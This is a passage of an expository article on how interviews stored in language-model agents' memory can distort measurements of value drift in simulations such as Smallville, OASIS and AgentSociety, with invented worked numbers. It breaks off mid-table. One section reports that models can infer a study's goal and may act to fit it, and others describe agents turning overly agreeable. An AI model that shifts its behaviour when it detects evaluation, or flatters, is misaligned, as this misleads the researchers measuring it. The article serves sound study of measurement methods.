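# Interviews Written into Agent Memory as a Source of Measurement Reactivity

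## Simulated agents with memory, and why researchers interview them

Measurement reactivity occurs when measuring something changes it, as when a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea. In social research, the familiar case is panel conditioning, where people answer or behave differently because they have been surveyed repeatedly. The same worry now applies to people simulated with language models. Researchers interview these characters to learn whether their values change during a simulation. If a character's answers are saved to its memory, they may resurface later and influence what it does, in which case the interview has changed what the researcher wanted to measure.

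### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. A user gives it some text, called the prompt, and it produces a likely continuation. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Because the training text contains many accounts of what people do and say, a prompt that describes a person and a situation tends to produce a plausible account of what that person would do.

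The model on its own carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. Anything that should influence its output has to be in the prompt, and prompts have a maximum length. That works for a single answer from a single character, but not for a character who has to live through several days, meet the neighbours and recognise them the next morning.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built the system that much later work takes as its pattern. They placed 25 agents in Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the game *The Sims*, and let them live there for two game days. The language model was gpt-3.5-turbo, long since outdated; the architecture around it has lasted better. (Verbs like "remember" and "decide" are shorthand when the subject is an agent. Park and colleagues attach the same warning to their own text.)

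An agent starts from a persona, a short description of who the character is. In Smallville, each persona was one paragraph. John Lin's described him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as one of John's first memories. Other designers build the persona by interview. *TUX* (2026), a study of tacit understanding between people and AI systems, describes agents that answer 45 open questions about their past, values, routines and goals. The system stores each question with its answer as a memory and retrieves the relevant ones when the agent later performs a task. These designers use the interview to build the agent, and they want it to shape what the agent does.

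Park and colleagues call the memory store the memory stream. It is a running list of short, timestamped sentences, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon becomes too long for the prompt, and summarising all of it does not work well either. When the model answered from a summary of all her experiences, Isabella, who works at the café, said she was passionate about collaborations for events and about cleanliness. When it answered from a handful of relevant records, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

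Retrieval selects those records by scoring how recent, important and relevant each one is, then adds them to the prompt. A record that isn't retrieved has no direct influence on the next action, though it may already have contributed to something that does.

One such channel is reflection, in which the agent summarises stored memories into general statements and stores those too. In Smallville this happened two or three times a game day, whenever enough important events had accumulated. The system gave the model the agent's 100 latest records and had it generate three high-level questions they could answer. It then retrieved memories for each question and had the model draw conclusions from them, citing the supporting records. For example, Klaus Mueller, a student, had to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with. He chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he passed most often, when he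 had only raw observations to draw on, but chose Maria when reflections were available, because the system had concluded that both of them cared about research. Reflections can build on earlier reflections, so a single event may keep influencing the agent through several layers of them.

The last part is planning. Without it, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch was reasonable at each of those times. Park and colleagues therefore had the model outline each day in five to eight blocks, then break these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent stores its plans in the same memory stream as everything else. At every time step, it perceives its surroundings, stores what it perceives, and either continues with the plan or reacts.

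A memory-bearing agent stores records of its experience and sees some of them again when it acts. The details vary by design. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) runs more than 10,000 agents whose memory has a fixed profile, a changing status (current needs, money) and a stream that links events to the agent's thoughts about them. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) mentions OASIS, a simulator that can handle up to a million agents.

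### What the Smallville interviews asked

In this setting, an interview is a set of questions that a researcher asks an agent about its views, values or plans. The agent answers in its own words or on a scale. Park and colleagues wrote 25 questions, five for each ability they wanted to test.

| Category | Example question | What a good answer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-knowledge | "What's your occupation?" | A stable picture of the character |
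| Memory | "Who is running for mayor?" | The right event or conversation |
| Plans | "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" | The stored plan |
| Reactions | "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" | Sensible behaviour in a surprise |
| Reflections | "What inspires you in life the most right now, and why?" | Conclusions from many experiences |

The interviews were used to judge how believable the agents were. One hundred people watched replays of an agent's life and ranked answers from the full system against answers from versions without some or all of the memory. The full system was rated highest, at 29.9, and the version without memory was rated lowest, at 21.2, slightly below crowdworkers who role-played the agents. So memory greatly affects what an agent says in an interview. None of the 25 questions was directly about the agent's values, and the raters had no reason to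 consider whether an answer would stay the same a week later.

A second set of questions came closer to measuring change. Park and colleagues asked every agent whether it knew of each other agent, at the start and end of the simulation. The share of possible pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Because these were questions of fact, the researchers could look up each claimed acquaintance in the memory stream, and they found 6 false claims among 453 responses. They could not have checked answers about values in the same way, because no record in the memory stream can establish whether an agent is, for example, generous.

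### Why ask about values at all

Value drift is a change over time in the values an agent states or acts on. It matters to anyone who wants simulated people to stand in for real ones. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) reports that Joon Sung Park, first author of the Smallville study, was most interested in such uses, for example testing how members of an online forum might respond to a measure against disinformation. If the simulated members' values gradually change, the researcher needs to detect the change and determine whether events in the simulation or some tendency of the language model caused it.

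In Smallville, other agents kept suggesting ideas for Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. Her interests had changed as well, which came to light when someone later asked whether she liked English literature and she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to be helpful had made the agents too agreeable.

An agent's behaviour reveals a value only when a situation calls for it, so an agent that never meets anyone in need leaves no evidence of its generosity. In an interview, the researcher can put the same question to every agent at any chosen moment and compare the answers over time. Some researchers ask agents directly whether they have changed. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) uses a prompt to ask agents in an artificial society whether a particular experience or period changed them. The prompt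 also includes how often each agent's leading disposition has changed and when it last changed, so the answer is mostly a paraphrase of the log.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) calls the reliability of self-report questionnaires for language models contested. Agents' answers can also differ from their behavior. Of the seven Smallville agents who missed Isabella's party despite an invitation, four told the interviewer they were interested in going but had made no plan to go.

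Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, used no interviews. They gave about 1,200 agents value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, and had them discuss contested topics in pairs, such as limits on farmers' use of water. After each discussion, the system wrote a summary into the agent's memory, including an estimate of how the exchange had affected its values. A second language model then judged from the conversations which values each agent expressed. By the stricter of two scoring rules, between 1.9% and 6.4% of agents drifted, depending on the model. Over half had never shown their assigned values, failing that test within their first two conversations. Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate because judging values from talk is subjective, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

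A researcher who interviews the agents only at the end, and compares their answers with the personas they started from, will count any mismatch that was there from the start as drift. Telling the two apart requires a measurement near the beginning. But if real drift affects only a few agents in a hundred, an early measurement that changes the later values of a few in a hundred would be enough to distort the result.

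### When the question comes

An interview cannot affect a simulation that has already ended. The main Smallville interviews took place after the last step, as do those in *UXAgent* (2025), a system for testing websites on simulated shoppers. In *UXAgent*, the researcher loads an agent's persona and the record of its finished session, then questions the agent about the experience.

Researchers also have good reasons to ask questions earlier. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of agents who hide their opinions in a group, begins by asking each agent in private what it thinks of a policy. This establishes, before the group discussion starts, that the agents hold the beliefs assigned to them. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence* gives agents the same short personality questionnaire before and after social interaction.

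It has become easy to question agents in the middle of a simulation run. Luo and Guan (2026), in *GOD*, present a control room for a town much like Smallville, from which an operator can pause the action and question one resident or all of them. In 14 test runs, they introduced an event or instruction, such as a public warning or a false rumour, and collected 140 answers beforehand and 252 afterwards. Their software has separate ASK and INTERVENE commands, and they call ASK a read-only interview because it does not modify the environment. Piao and colleagues likewise say that their agents can answer questions without interrupting what they are doing.

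These assurances cover the simulated town and the agent's current activity, but not its memory. An answer that changes nothing in the town can still enter the memory the agent uses to make its next decisions. A written interview is one whose questions and answers enter the agent's memory and can later be retrieved. The persona interviews in *TUX* are written interviews by design, but a researcher who wants only to observe may conduct one by accident.

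### The agent in the dry town

Suppose a simulated town is running short of water. On day 1 a researcher asks one of its agents whether it would share its water with a stranger, and the agent says yes. The shortage gets worse, and on day 10 a stranger asks the agent for water. The researcher wants to know whether the shortage has made the agent less willing to share than it said it was on day 1.

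Suppose also that the agent would have refused to share its water by day 10 if nobody had interviewed it. Scarcity has changed its values, and a good measurement would detect that change. But the agent's prompt on day 10 includes a line from the interview in which it said it would share, so it hands over the water. The researcher sees that the agent said yes on day 1 and shared on day 10, and records no drift.

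The argument that something like this happens in real studies has four premises:

1. The simulation stores the agent's interview answer in its memory.
2. Retrieval brings the answer back into the prompt when a related choice arises.
3. The model treats the answer as a commitment, so that the agent acts to match what it said earlier because the prompt presents those words as its own. This is the commitment effect.
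4. The agent therefore acts differently from how it would have acted unasked.

The fourth premise adds to the third that an interview changes what an agent does only if the earlier answer favors a different action from the one the agent would otherwise have taken. An agent that would have shared its water anyway may have its earlier "yes" in the prompt, and may even act on it, without the interview having changed its behavior.

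If all four premises hold, such interviews give a biased measure of drift. The researcher wants to know how ten days of shortage change an agent, but the interviews measure how shortage changes an agent that has its own promise recorded in memory. In the dry town, this bias makes the agent's values look steadier than they would have been without the interviews.

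## What counts as a change caused by the interview

In the dry town, the agent shared its water on day 10 because of something it had told a researcher on day 1. Calling this an effect of the interview implies a comparison with a second, unobserved town, where the same agent goes through the same shortage with no record of the conversation. The effect is the difference between what the agent does in the two towns.

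### The definition

Take an agent just before a researcher interviews it, with everything its memory holds at that moment. Let *A* (asked) be its later behaviour if the interview goes into its memory, and let *U* (unasked) be its later behaviour if the interview leaves no trace. Then:

reactivity = *A* − *U*

The two histories have to be identical only up to the interview. Any later difference caused by the interview counts towards the effect. If the agent tells a neighbour about its promise and the neighbour reminds it on day 10, the reminder is part of the reactivity, because the agent would not have made the promise without the interview.

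Because the model retains nothing between prompts, an interview can affect an agent's later behavior only through traces left in the agent's memory or surroundings. Removing every trace therefore undoes the interview completely, which is impossible with a person.

This holds even when a question has a large immediate effect. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight language models and tracked the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple readouts trained to tell, for example, a happy response from a sad one. Asking a model to rate its own state shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading after the next ordinary message. A question about the length of the model's last response shifted it just as far. But every question and rating was left out of the continuing conversation,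 so the later turns could not depend on them, and reactivity was zero by the definition above. Leaving them out did not make the ratings accurate, since they mostly tracked the model's state after the question rather than before it.

### The arithmetic of a biased measurement

All the numbers in this example are invented. On day 0, before any interview, 80% of the agents in the dry town share water with a stranger who asks. By day 10, 60% share if nobody has interviewed them. If a researcher interviewed them on day 0 and the software kept the record, 70% share. With *S* for the starting level:

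- true drift = *U* − *S* = 60 − 80 = −20 points
- reactivity = *A* − *U* = 70 − 60 = +10 points
- measured drift = *A* − *S* = 70 − 80 = −10 points

Measured drift is always the sum of the other two. Here the interviews hide half of the change.

Interviews can also exaggerate the effect of a drought. Suppose the researcher asks the harder question of whether agents would share their water if their own families were running short. Many say no. On day 10 those refusals reappear in their prompts, and only 50% share, down from 80%. The drought accounts for 20 points of the fall and the interview for the other 10. A third possibility is that the drought has no effect and the interview alone lowers sharing.

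| Invented case | Day 0 | Day 10, unasked | Day 10, asked | True drift | Reactivity | Measured drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview hides drift | 80% | 60% | 70% | −20 | +10 | −10 |
| Interview exaggerates drift | 80% | 60% | 50% | −20 | −10 | −30 |
| Interview creates drift | 80% | 80% | 70% | 0 | −10 | −10 |

In both the top and bottom rows, a researcher whose agents were all interviewed sees the same measured drift, from 80% to 70%, and can't tell whether the drought caused a fall twice that large or had no effect.

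An average can also hide reactivity. Suppose ten agents share only because of their stored answers, and ten others refuse only because of theirs. Average reactivity is zero, but twenty agents have acted differently. This matters for any study that counts how many agents changed, not just how far the group moved.

### Later behaviour and later answers

*A* and *U* can stand for what agents do or for what they say in a later interview. An interview can affect one without affecting the other. An agent might retrieve its earlier "yes", repeat it to the researcher on day 10, and still turn the stranger away.

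There is evidence that answers can stay stable while behaviour does not. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models questionnaires about how they intended to behave, followed by tasks that tested how they did behave, first in one conversation and then in separate conversations. One task, modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, tested sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others. Across matched settings, the models' questionnaire answers in the two arrangements correlated at 0.59, while their behaviour correlated at −0.02. So even if interviewed and uninterviewed agents give the same answers on day 10, they may not treat strangers the same way.

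Some studies take the change in answers as their main result. In *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), simulated residents answer five questions on a scale from 1 to 10, including how far they trust the municipality to manage the water network. They then receive a message, react to it in writing three times over a simulated day, and answer the same five questions again. A control group receives no message. Comparing the groups isolates the effect of the message, provided the first round of questions affects both groups equally. The comparison can't show the effect of that first round, because both groups answer it.

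Comparing an early answer with later behaviour adds another error. Suppose 95% of the agents in the first invented case say on day 0 that they would share, but only 80% do. A researcher who compares that 95% with the 70% who share on day 10 will report a fall of 25 points. That figure is the initial 15-point gap between answers and behaviour, plus 20 points of true drift, minus 10 points of reactivity. It is close to the true drift only because the two errors partly cancel.

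### Changes with other causes

The researcher wants to measure drift through experience. The drought, the neighbours' quarrels and the empty well are present whether or not anyone conducts an interview, so their effect appears in *U* − *S*. An experience contributes to reactivity only to the extent that the interview caused it or changed how the agent responded to it.

Random variation would make two runs differ even if neither contained an interview. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same agent with the same memories may share water in one run and refuse in the next. *A* and *U* therefore have to be averages over many possible runs. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), a study that interviews its agents before and after a simulation, asks each agent every question three times and treats answers that stay the same as more settled beliefs. This repetition shows how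 much an agent's answers vary at one moment, but not how differently the whole ten days might have gone, since one chance meeting on day 2 can alter everything after it.

Consistency within a single interview is harder to separate from reactivity. The agents in *Lyfe Agents* update their memory between interview questions, so an early answer can influence a later one. Kocielnik and colleagues compared how strongly stated intentions correlated with behaviour when the questionnaire was still in the prompt and when the task was in a separate conversation. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which shows how much a visible answer can matter. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, which suggests a tendency that doesn't depend on seeing the earlier answers. In a simulation, the interview may have ended days earlier, so its answers can have that kind of influence only if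 the agent retrieves them, and even then they may not act as a commitment.

An agent may also guess that someone is studying it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers, distinguishes three ways this distorts experiments on people: they act to fit what they think the experimenter's aim is (demand characteristics), change because they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect), or give the respectable answer (social desirability bias). When the auditors gave six recent language models the instructions from the simulations and explicitly asked them to infer the goal, the models were right in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models, including GPT-4o, the figure was 50.8%.

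The models identified the study's goal about 95% of the time for bargaining games, 66% for studies of opinion change, and 25% for open-ended agent societies. The last group is the closest to Smallville, but it contained only ten studies. Also, a model that can name the experiment when asked may not be reasoning about it while it plays a shopkeeper.

The auditors found a change in behaviour in one of the experiments they reran. It tested whether agents in groups of three would sort each other into friends and enemies as a textbook theory of social balance predicts. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, 60.7% of the outcomes fitted the theory. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, in a design meant to hide the experiment's purpose, 34.4% did. The redesign also gave the agents less information, so hiding the purpose may not explain the whole fall.

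If agents can tell from the scenario that they are in an experiment, they can tell in both the asked and the unasked town, and the effect largely cancels out of *A* − *U*. But an agent may also infer from the interviews that generosity is under study, because it keeps finding questions about generosity in its memory, and give away its water for that reason. That change is reactivity, even though a promise didn't cause it.

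### Why a small bias matters when drift is small

Drift was 20 points in the invented example, so an error of one point would hardly matter, but real drift can be far smaller. In the study by Atif and colleagues, the judge placed each agent on two five-point scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival (a priority on economic and physical security) to self-expression. An agent had drifted if its position over its whole history of conversations differed from its position in the first two. Under the strict rule, only a clear leaning towards a pole counted as expressing it, while "balanced" also counted under the lenient rule.

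| Model running the agents | Drifted, strict rule | Drifted, lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.4% | 2.4% |

With about 1,200 agents, GPT-4o's drift rates of 1.9% under the strict rule and 0.8% under the lenient one amount to roughly 23 and 10 agents. Suppose, as another invented case, that a researcher had interviewed these agents and that the stored answers had kept one in every hundred from drifting. GPT-4o's strict rate would have fallen by more than half, to 0.9%, and Gemma's by about a sixth. GPT-4o's lenient rate would have fallen to zero. If the interviews had instead caused drift in one agent in a hundred that would otherwise have remained stable, GPT-4o's lenient rate would have more than doubled.

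Comparisons between models are fragile for the same reason. GPT-4o and Gemini differ by 0.2 points under the lenient rule, so their order could reverse if the interviews affected one model's agents slightly more than the other's.

The measure has its own problems, which probably make drift look smaller than it is. It compares an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two and is about six conversations long on average. The printed prompt also has the judge give both ratings in a single reply, which may encourage it to make them agree. On a sample of 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These problems aren't reactivity, because rereading a finished transcript can't change what an agent did, but they would make an interview effect of one or two points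 hard to detect.

### Three hard cases

A change counts as reactivity if the questions that caused it would not have come up had nobody wanted to measure anything. Suppose a journalist lives in the dry town and asks residents whether they would share their water. If she belongs to the town the researcher set out to study, she also asks her questions in the unasked town, and their effect on the residents is drift through experience. If the researcher added her to collect the answers, the unasked town has no journalist, and everything that follows from her questions is reactivity, including the effect of her article on people she never met. This is true even if the two conversations are identical word for word. A fictional setting doesn't settle which case applies, because a research interview can be presented as part of the fiction. In *Lyfe Agents*, the agent experiences a research interview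 as a chat with someone called "the interviewer".

Similarly, if the designers built agents that write about their values in a diary every evening, those entries exist with or without an interview, and their effects are part of how such agents develop. The agents in Atif and colleagues' study do something close. At each turn of a discussion, the prompt has the agent decide whether to incorporate the other person's values, explore them, dismiss them or remain undecided, and the system carries these reflections into memory. The prompt also includes a reminder that values are deeply ingrained and take time to change, which may itself reduce drift. These effects aren't reactivity in a study of agents built that way, but they limit what the study can establish about agents built differently. But if a researcher adds a diary in order to read it, the diary is a written interview without an interviewer.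 And if an agent writes about a researcher's interview in its ordinary diary, the entry is a trace of the interview, even after someone deletes the transcript.

The last case is a question that makes an agent think of something new. An agent in the dry town has never considered that strangers might come for water. A researcher asks what it would do, and it says it isn't sure. That evening it retrieves the conversation and fills some extra jars. On day 10 it has water to spare and gives some away. The agent made no promise, so there was no commitment effect, but the interview still changed what it did, and the definition counts that change. A difference between *A* and *U* therefore establishes the last premise of the argument without establishing the one about commitment. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale, where models asked only to evaluate a policy tended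 to adopt it. When the question itself causes the change, deleting only the agent's answer from memory would not remove the effect.

### Is an interview just one more experience?

Someone could object that the distinction is artificial, because agents change in response to what happens to them, and an interview is one of those events. Its record is stored in the memory stream with the quarrels and the empty well, and the retrieval step may treat them all the same way. On this view, a sharing rate of 70% accurately describes agents who have lived through a drought and an interview.

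That last sentence is true, and for some studies it is all the researcher needs. If the agents represent members of a survey panel, whom interviewers question every year, the interviews belong in the simulated history. Leaving them out would make the agents less like the people they represent. The researcher would still have to check that interviews affect agents the way they affect people.

Most questions about drift, however, are about agents that nobody interviews. A researcher who asks how a drought affects a town's generosity wants the answer for a town without interviews. That answer is 60%, and 70% is still wrong even if the interview counts as an experience. The error won't average out as chance events tend to, because the researcher interviews every agent in the sample about the value under study. Similarly, if a relief truck delivered water only to the towns under observation, the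 delivery would be a real event in the residents' lives, but any researcher would account for it when estimating the drought's effect.

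## How interview answers get into an agent's memory

Researchers record an agent's interview answers in a log, which is a file or database that people read, usually after the simulation is over. The first premise is true only if the simulator also writes the answers to the agent's memory, the store from which the software fills the agent's later prompts. Some simulators do this and others write only to the log, so the premise is true of only some studies. Published descriptions often don't make clear whether the answers went into memory.

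### The log and the memory

OASIS, which simulates the users of a social media site, keeps the interview log separate from the agents' memory. CAMEL-AI, the open-source project that develops OASIS, added an interview action in June 2025. The researcher's program picks an agent and supplies a question, and the agent answers. In CAMEL-AI's *Interview*, a guide with worked code, the log is a database table named `trace`. Each row holds the agent's number, the time, the question and the response, and the researcher queries the table at the end.

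CAMEL-AI's *Social Agent*, the reference page for setting up agents, lists a separate option, `interview_record`, that determines whether the question and answer from an OASIS interview also go into the agent's memory. The option is False by default, so the interview stays out of memory unless the researcher sets it to True. CAMEL-AI describes its agents' memory as a way to store earlier exchanges and use them as context in new ones, so an answer stored there can become context for later exchanges.

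The setting matters because the guide recommends interviewing agents before and after significant events, after controversial posts, and at regular intervals to track changes of opinion, and in these designs agents go on acting after they have answered. The guide doesn't mention `interview_record`, so a researcher who follows it will leave the option at its default. They will get the safer result without knowing there was a choice, and probably won't report the setting.

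Recording the interviews would be harmless in the guide's own example. Over six time steps, one agent posts that the Earth is flat, another posts that it isn't, and the program interviews three agents about the subject. None of the three acts again after its interview, so a stored answer couldn't affect later behaviour. In a longer simulation, though, storing one of the answers would be a problem, because the researcher's script makes an agent post "Earth is not flat" and later asks the same agent why it believes this. With recording on, the agent's memory would hold its reasons for a position that the script had assigned to it.

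CAMEL-AI also warns researchers not to include interviewing in the list of actions that agents can choose, because the agents could then interview each other. Those interviews would be part of the simulated world, like the questions of a journalist who lives in the dry town. The guide's query selects every row marked as an interview, so it would return the agents' interviews along with the researcher's.

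### When the software saves every reply

LangChain, a library for building programs on language models, includes a version of the Smallville agent whose source code shows how it stores interview answers. When someone speaks to the agent, the program builds a prompt from the agent's self-summary, status, relevant and recent memories, and the words just spoken. It then takes the first line of the model's reply and saves the question and answer together in one sentence, in the form "Tommie observed [the remark] and said [the reply]". It saves every exchange except those in which the reply lacks the expected marker for continuing or ending the conversation.

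LangChain's tutorial uses this same method for interviews. Its main character, Tommie, answers three questions under the heading "Pre-Interview" before going through a day of 28 scripted events. The program puts the name "Person A" in front of each question and passes it to the dialogue method, which saves the question and answer in Tommie's memory as a conversation with Person A.

The tutorial's printed output suggests that one of these answers influenced a later summary of Tommie. He started with seven memories, including his childhood dog, the long drive and the noisy road, and the model summarised him as a tired, hungry man moving into a new home. Then the author asked what he liked to do, and he said that he enjoyed design, was talkative and liked meeting new people. Twenty events later, a new summary included all three details. Neither those events nor his reactions to them mention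 design.

Two of the three are also in his persona, whose traits include "likes design" and "talkative". But the program adds the traits to the finished summary and doesn't pass them to the model that writes it. In a summary requested before Tommie had any memories, the model wrote that it had no statements about him, although his traits were already set. The interview is therefore the most likely source. A single printed run can't prove this, because it includes no uninterviewed Tommie for comparison, and the model could have inferred that a man who spends the morning at a job fair likes meeting people.

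The self-summary goes into every prompt in which the agent reacts or speaks, so this one was in Tommie's prompts for his remaining eight events. It couldn't have changed what happened to him, because the list of events was fixed. A later summary, written after he had talked to another agent, mentions neither design nor meeting people.

The software also saves wrong answers. That evening, the author asked Tommie about his childhood dog, and he said he had never had one, although his first memory was of Bruno, the dog he had as a child. Under the rule in the source code, the software saved this denial too, leaving Tommie with two incompatible records, one of which existed only because the author had asked. His next summary followed the older record and mentioned fond memories of a childhood pet.

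Eve, the other character, is a career counsellor who is about to meet Tommie. In her "interview", the author tells her that Tommie may be anxious and asks her to keep the conversation going with as many questions as possible, and she agrees. After she and Tommie have talked, her summary describes someone who tries to keep conversations going to make others comfortable. The interview went well beyond measuring Eve's views, because the author gave her an instruction and she promised to follow it. A reader told only that both agents were interviewed before they met would not guess this.

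An interview can alter this kind of memory even if the program doesn't save the answers. To answer a question, the program retrieves relevant memories and updates the time it last used each one. Recency is part of the retrieval score, so a question about generosity makes the agent's older memories of generosity count as recent again. Deleting the interview without also resetting those times would not restore the agent to its earlier state.

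### When the description leaves it open

The agents in *Lyfe Agents* change during an interview by design. The agent first summarizes its situation using the 15 memories most relevant to the opening question. The software then updates both the summary and the memory between questions, which makes follow-up questions possible. In one scenario, the researchers ask a doctor whether he knows how a woman named Marta is doing, and then ask, "Can you diagnose it?", which makes sense only if the agent remembers the first question.

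The researchers don't state whether memory updates from an interview before the simulation carry over into it, but their study of school clubs provides indirect evidence. They asked eight simulated students which club they would join, and repeated the interview three times, resetting the agent each time so that no repeat could draw on an earlier one. They report three interviews per student before the simulation but 18 afterwards, three for each of six simulations. Interviewing the students afresh before every simulation would have produced 18 early interviews per student too. So most of the simulations probably began with agents that nobody had just interviewed, unless all six started from a copy saved after the early interviews. The "before" results of a murder mystery fit the same pattern, since they are all 0%, 33% or 100%, as three interviews could produce. A statement of whether the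 agents were reset after the last early interview would have been better evidence.

The sentence is useful because an interview that did carry over could change the agent's summaries as well as add a record. In this design, the newest information goes into the agent's running summary. The software periodically splits the summary into pieces and moves them to recent memory. When recent memory fills up, the software groups similar items, condenses each group and moves the result to long-term memory. An interview answer that went through these steps might survive only as part of a paraphrase, with nothing to show that it came from an interview.

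An interview answer might also displace an older memory. To prevent repetition, the software deletes older memories that closely resemble new ones, in both recent memory and long-term memory, which includes the agent's backstory. Interviews tend to make agents restate their backstories, and a close enough restatement could cause the software to delete the original. In the dry town, an agent might begin with a memory of its grandmother giving water to travellers and, after an interview, have only a summary that says it values sharing. Removing the interview afterwards would then leave the agent with less than it had at the start. *Lyfe Agents* does not report this happening, but the rules it describes would allow it.

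In the first version of AgentSociety, Piao and colleagues send interview questions to an agent through a messaging system, and the agent answers from its internal state and its surroundings. Files and a database keep the agents' profiles, states, thoughts, dialogues and survey responses, which researchers can browse during or after the run. Piao and colleagues say that interviews don't interrupt an agent's ongoing actions, but that doesn't settle whether the agent stores the interviews in its own memory.

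The messaging system has separate addresses for messages from other agents, chat messages from users, and surveys. The software could therefore store messages from other agents and discard a researcher's questions, but Piao and colleagues don't say that it does. In one of their interventions, they send agents a message, such as a hurricane warning, to see how the agents adjust their plans. Since a message from outside the simulated world can have lasting effects on these agents, readers need to know whether a researcher's question can too.

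### When questions are read-only

AgentSociety 2's guide to interacting with a simulation makes the stronger claim that the `ask` command queries the simulation without modifying its state. A separate command, `intervene`, changes the agents or their environment. AgentSociety's examples use `ask` for surveys, such as a rating of satisfaction from 1 to 5, and for repeated measurements of mood before an event, shortly after it and much later. Storing answers in memory would do the most harm in repeated measurements, because agents act between one question and the next.

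Researchers can test this claim by copying an agent's workspace folder, asking the agent a question and then comparing the folder with the copy. According to AgentSociety's *Using Agents*, this folder holds everything about the agent that changes and lasts from one step to the next, and the software rebuilds the agent's context from it at every step. If the files are identical, the agent therefore takes nothing from the interview into its next step. Any differences show exactly what the question added.

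An answer can still affect the agents through the researcher's own program. In one of AgentSociety's examples, the program asks what is happening before it runs each step, and broadcasts an alert if the answer contains the word "emergency". The question isn't stored in any agent's memory, but the alert may be. This is fine if the researcher wants to study a town with an alarm system. But if the questions were meant only to measure how worried the residents were, anything the residents do in response to the alert is reactivity.

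### What researchers have to report

In the table below, only the entry for LangChain's agent is based on source code. The others are based on papers and documentation, which describe what the software should do. An error or a new version could make these entries wrong.

| System | Researcher's log | Agent's memory | Can the agent retrieve the interview later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain's generative agent | Left to the researcher; the tutorial prints the answers | Question and answer, saved as one sentence | Yes |
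| OASIS with `interview_record` on | `trace` table | Question and answer | Yes |
| OASIS by default | `trace` table | Nothing | No |
| *Lyfe Agents* | Undocumented | Updated between questions | During the interview, yes; in the simulation, undocumented |
| AgentSociety 1 | Files and a database | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| AgentSociety 2 with `ask` | Left to the researcher's program | Nothing | No |

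OASIS appears twice, so naming the simulator in a methods section isn't enough. Researchers should also report the version, the value of any setting that controls storage, when each interview took place, and whether the agent acted again afterwards. If no agent did anything after the first interview, there is no risk and the other details hardly matter.

If the agents kept acting after the interview, readers need to know everything it added or changed in their memory: the question, the answer, any summary the agent wrote in preparation, and any new timestamps on older memories. Researchers who reset their agents should say what point they reset them to. Resetting between repeated interviews keeps each interview from affecting the next, but researchers must also reset the agents after the last one to protect the rest of the simulation. Researchers should also report any part of the program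 that responds to the answers.

Comparing each agent's memory just before and just after the interview would cover most of this. For the dry town, the report could be as short as this: "We interviewed all agents on days 1, 4 and 7, with recording to memory switched off. Each agent's stored memory was identical before and after the interview." The researcher has to make the comparison during the study because an agent's memory at the end of the run may no longer show what the interview added or replaced.

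If the interviews did go into memory, the researchers should print at least one stored record exactly as the agent would see it. LangChain's software would store the day-1 interview in the dry town as a remark that Person A asked about sharing water and the agent said it would share. In a design that condenses memories, the same interview might become a statement that the agent is generous. When a stranger asks for water, a model may treat a record of what the agent once said quite differently from a description of its character.

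## When a stored answer is retrieved later

The second premise is that retrieval brings a stored answer back into the prompt when the agent faces a related choice. This depends on the rule that selects memories and on what else the agent has stored by then.

### How Smallville ranks memories

In Smallville, the software gives every memory a score and adds the highest-scoring ones to the prompt until it is full. Park and colleagues define the score as a weighted sum, with all three weights set to 1:

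score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. It halves in just under six days.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the memory when it is created. The rating prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date.
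- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists.

Before adding the three terms, the software rescales each one so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This gives recency more influence than its slow decay alone would. A memory that has never been retrieved still has a raw recency of 0.79 after two days, but it counts as 0 if that is the lowest value in the agent's memory.

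Relevance also depends on what the software searches for. When a Smallville agent notices someone, the software searches the agent's memory for its relationship with that person and for what that person is doing. In the dry town, "The stranger is asking for water" would closely match an interview about sharing water with strangers. If the stranger only knocked at the door, the match would be much weaker. The software then summarises what it finds, so the interview answer may reach the prompt as a paraphrase.

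### The dry town in numbers

Suppose the researcher interviews the agent on day 7, and it says it would share its water. The stranger arrives 72 hours later. Three hours before that, the agent swept its porch. Apart from the decay factor, all the inputs here are invented:

| Input | Interview answer | Sweeping the porch | Range across the agent's memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
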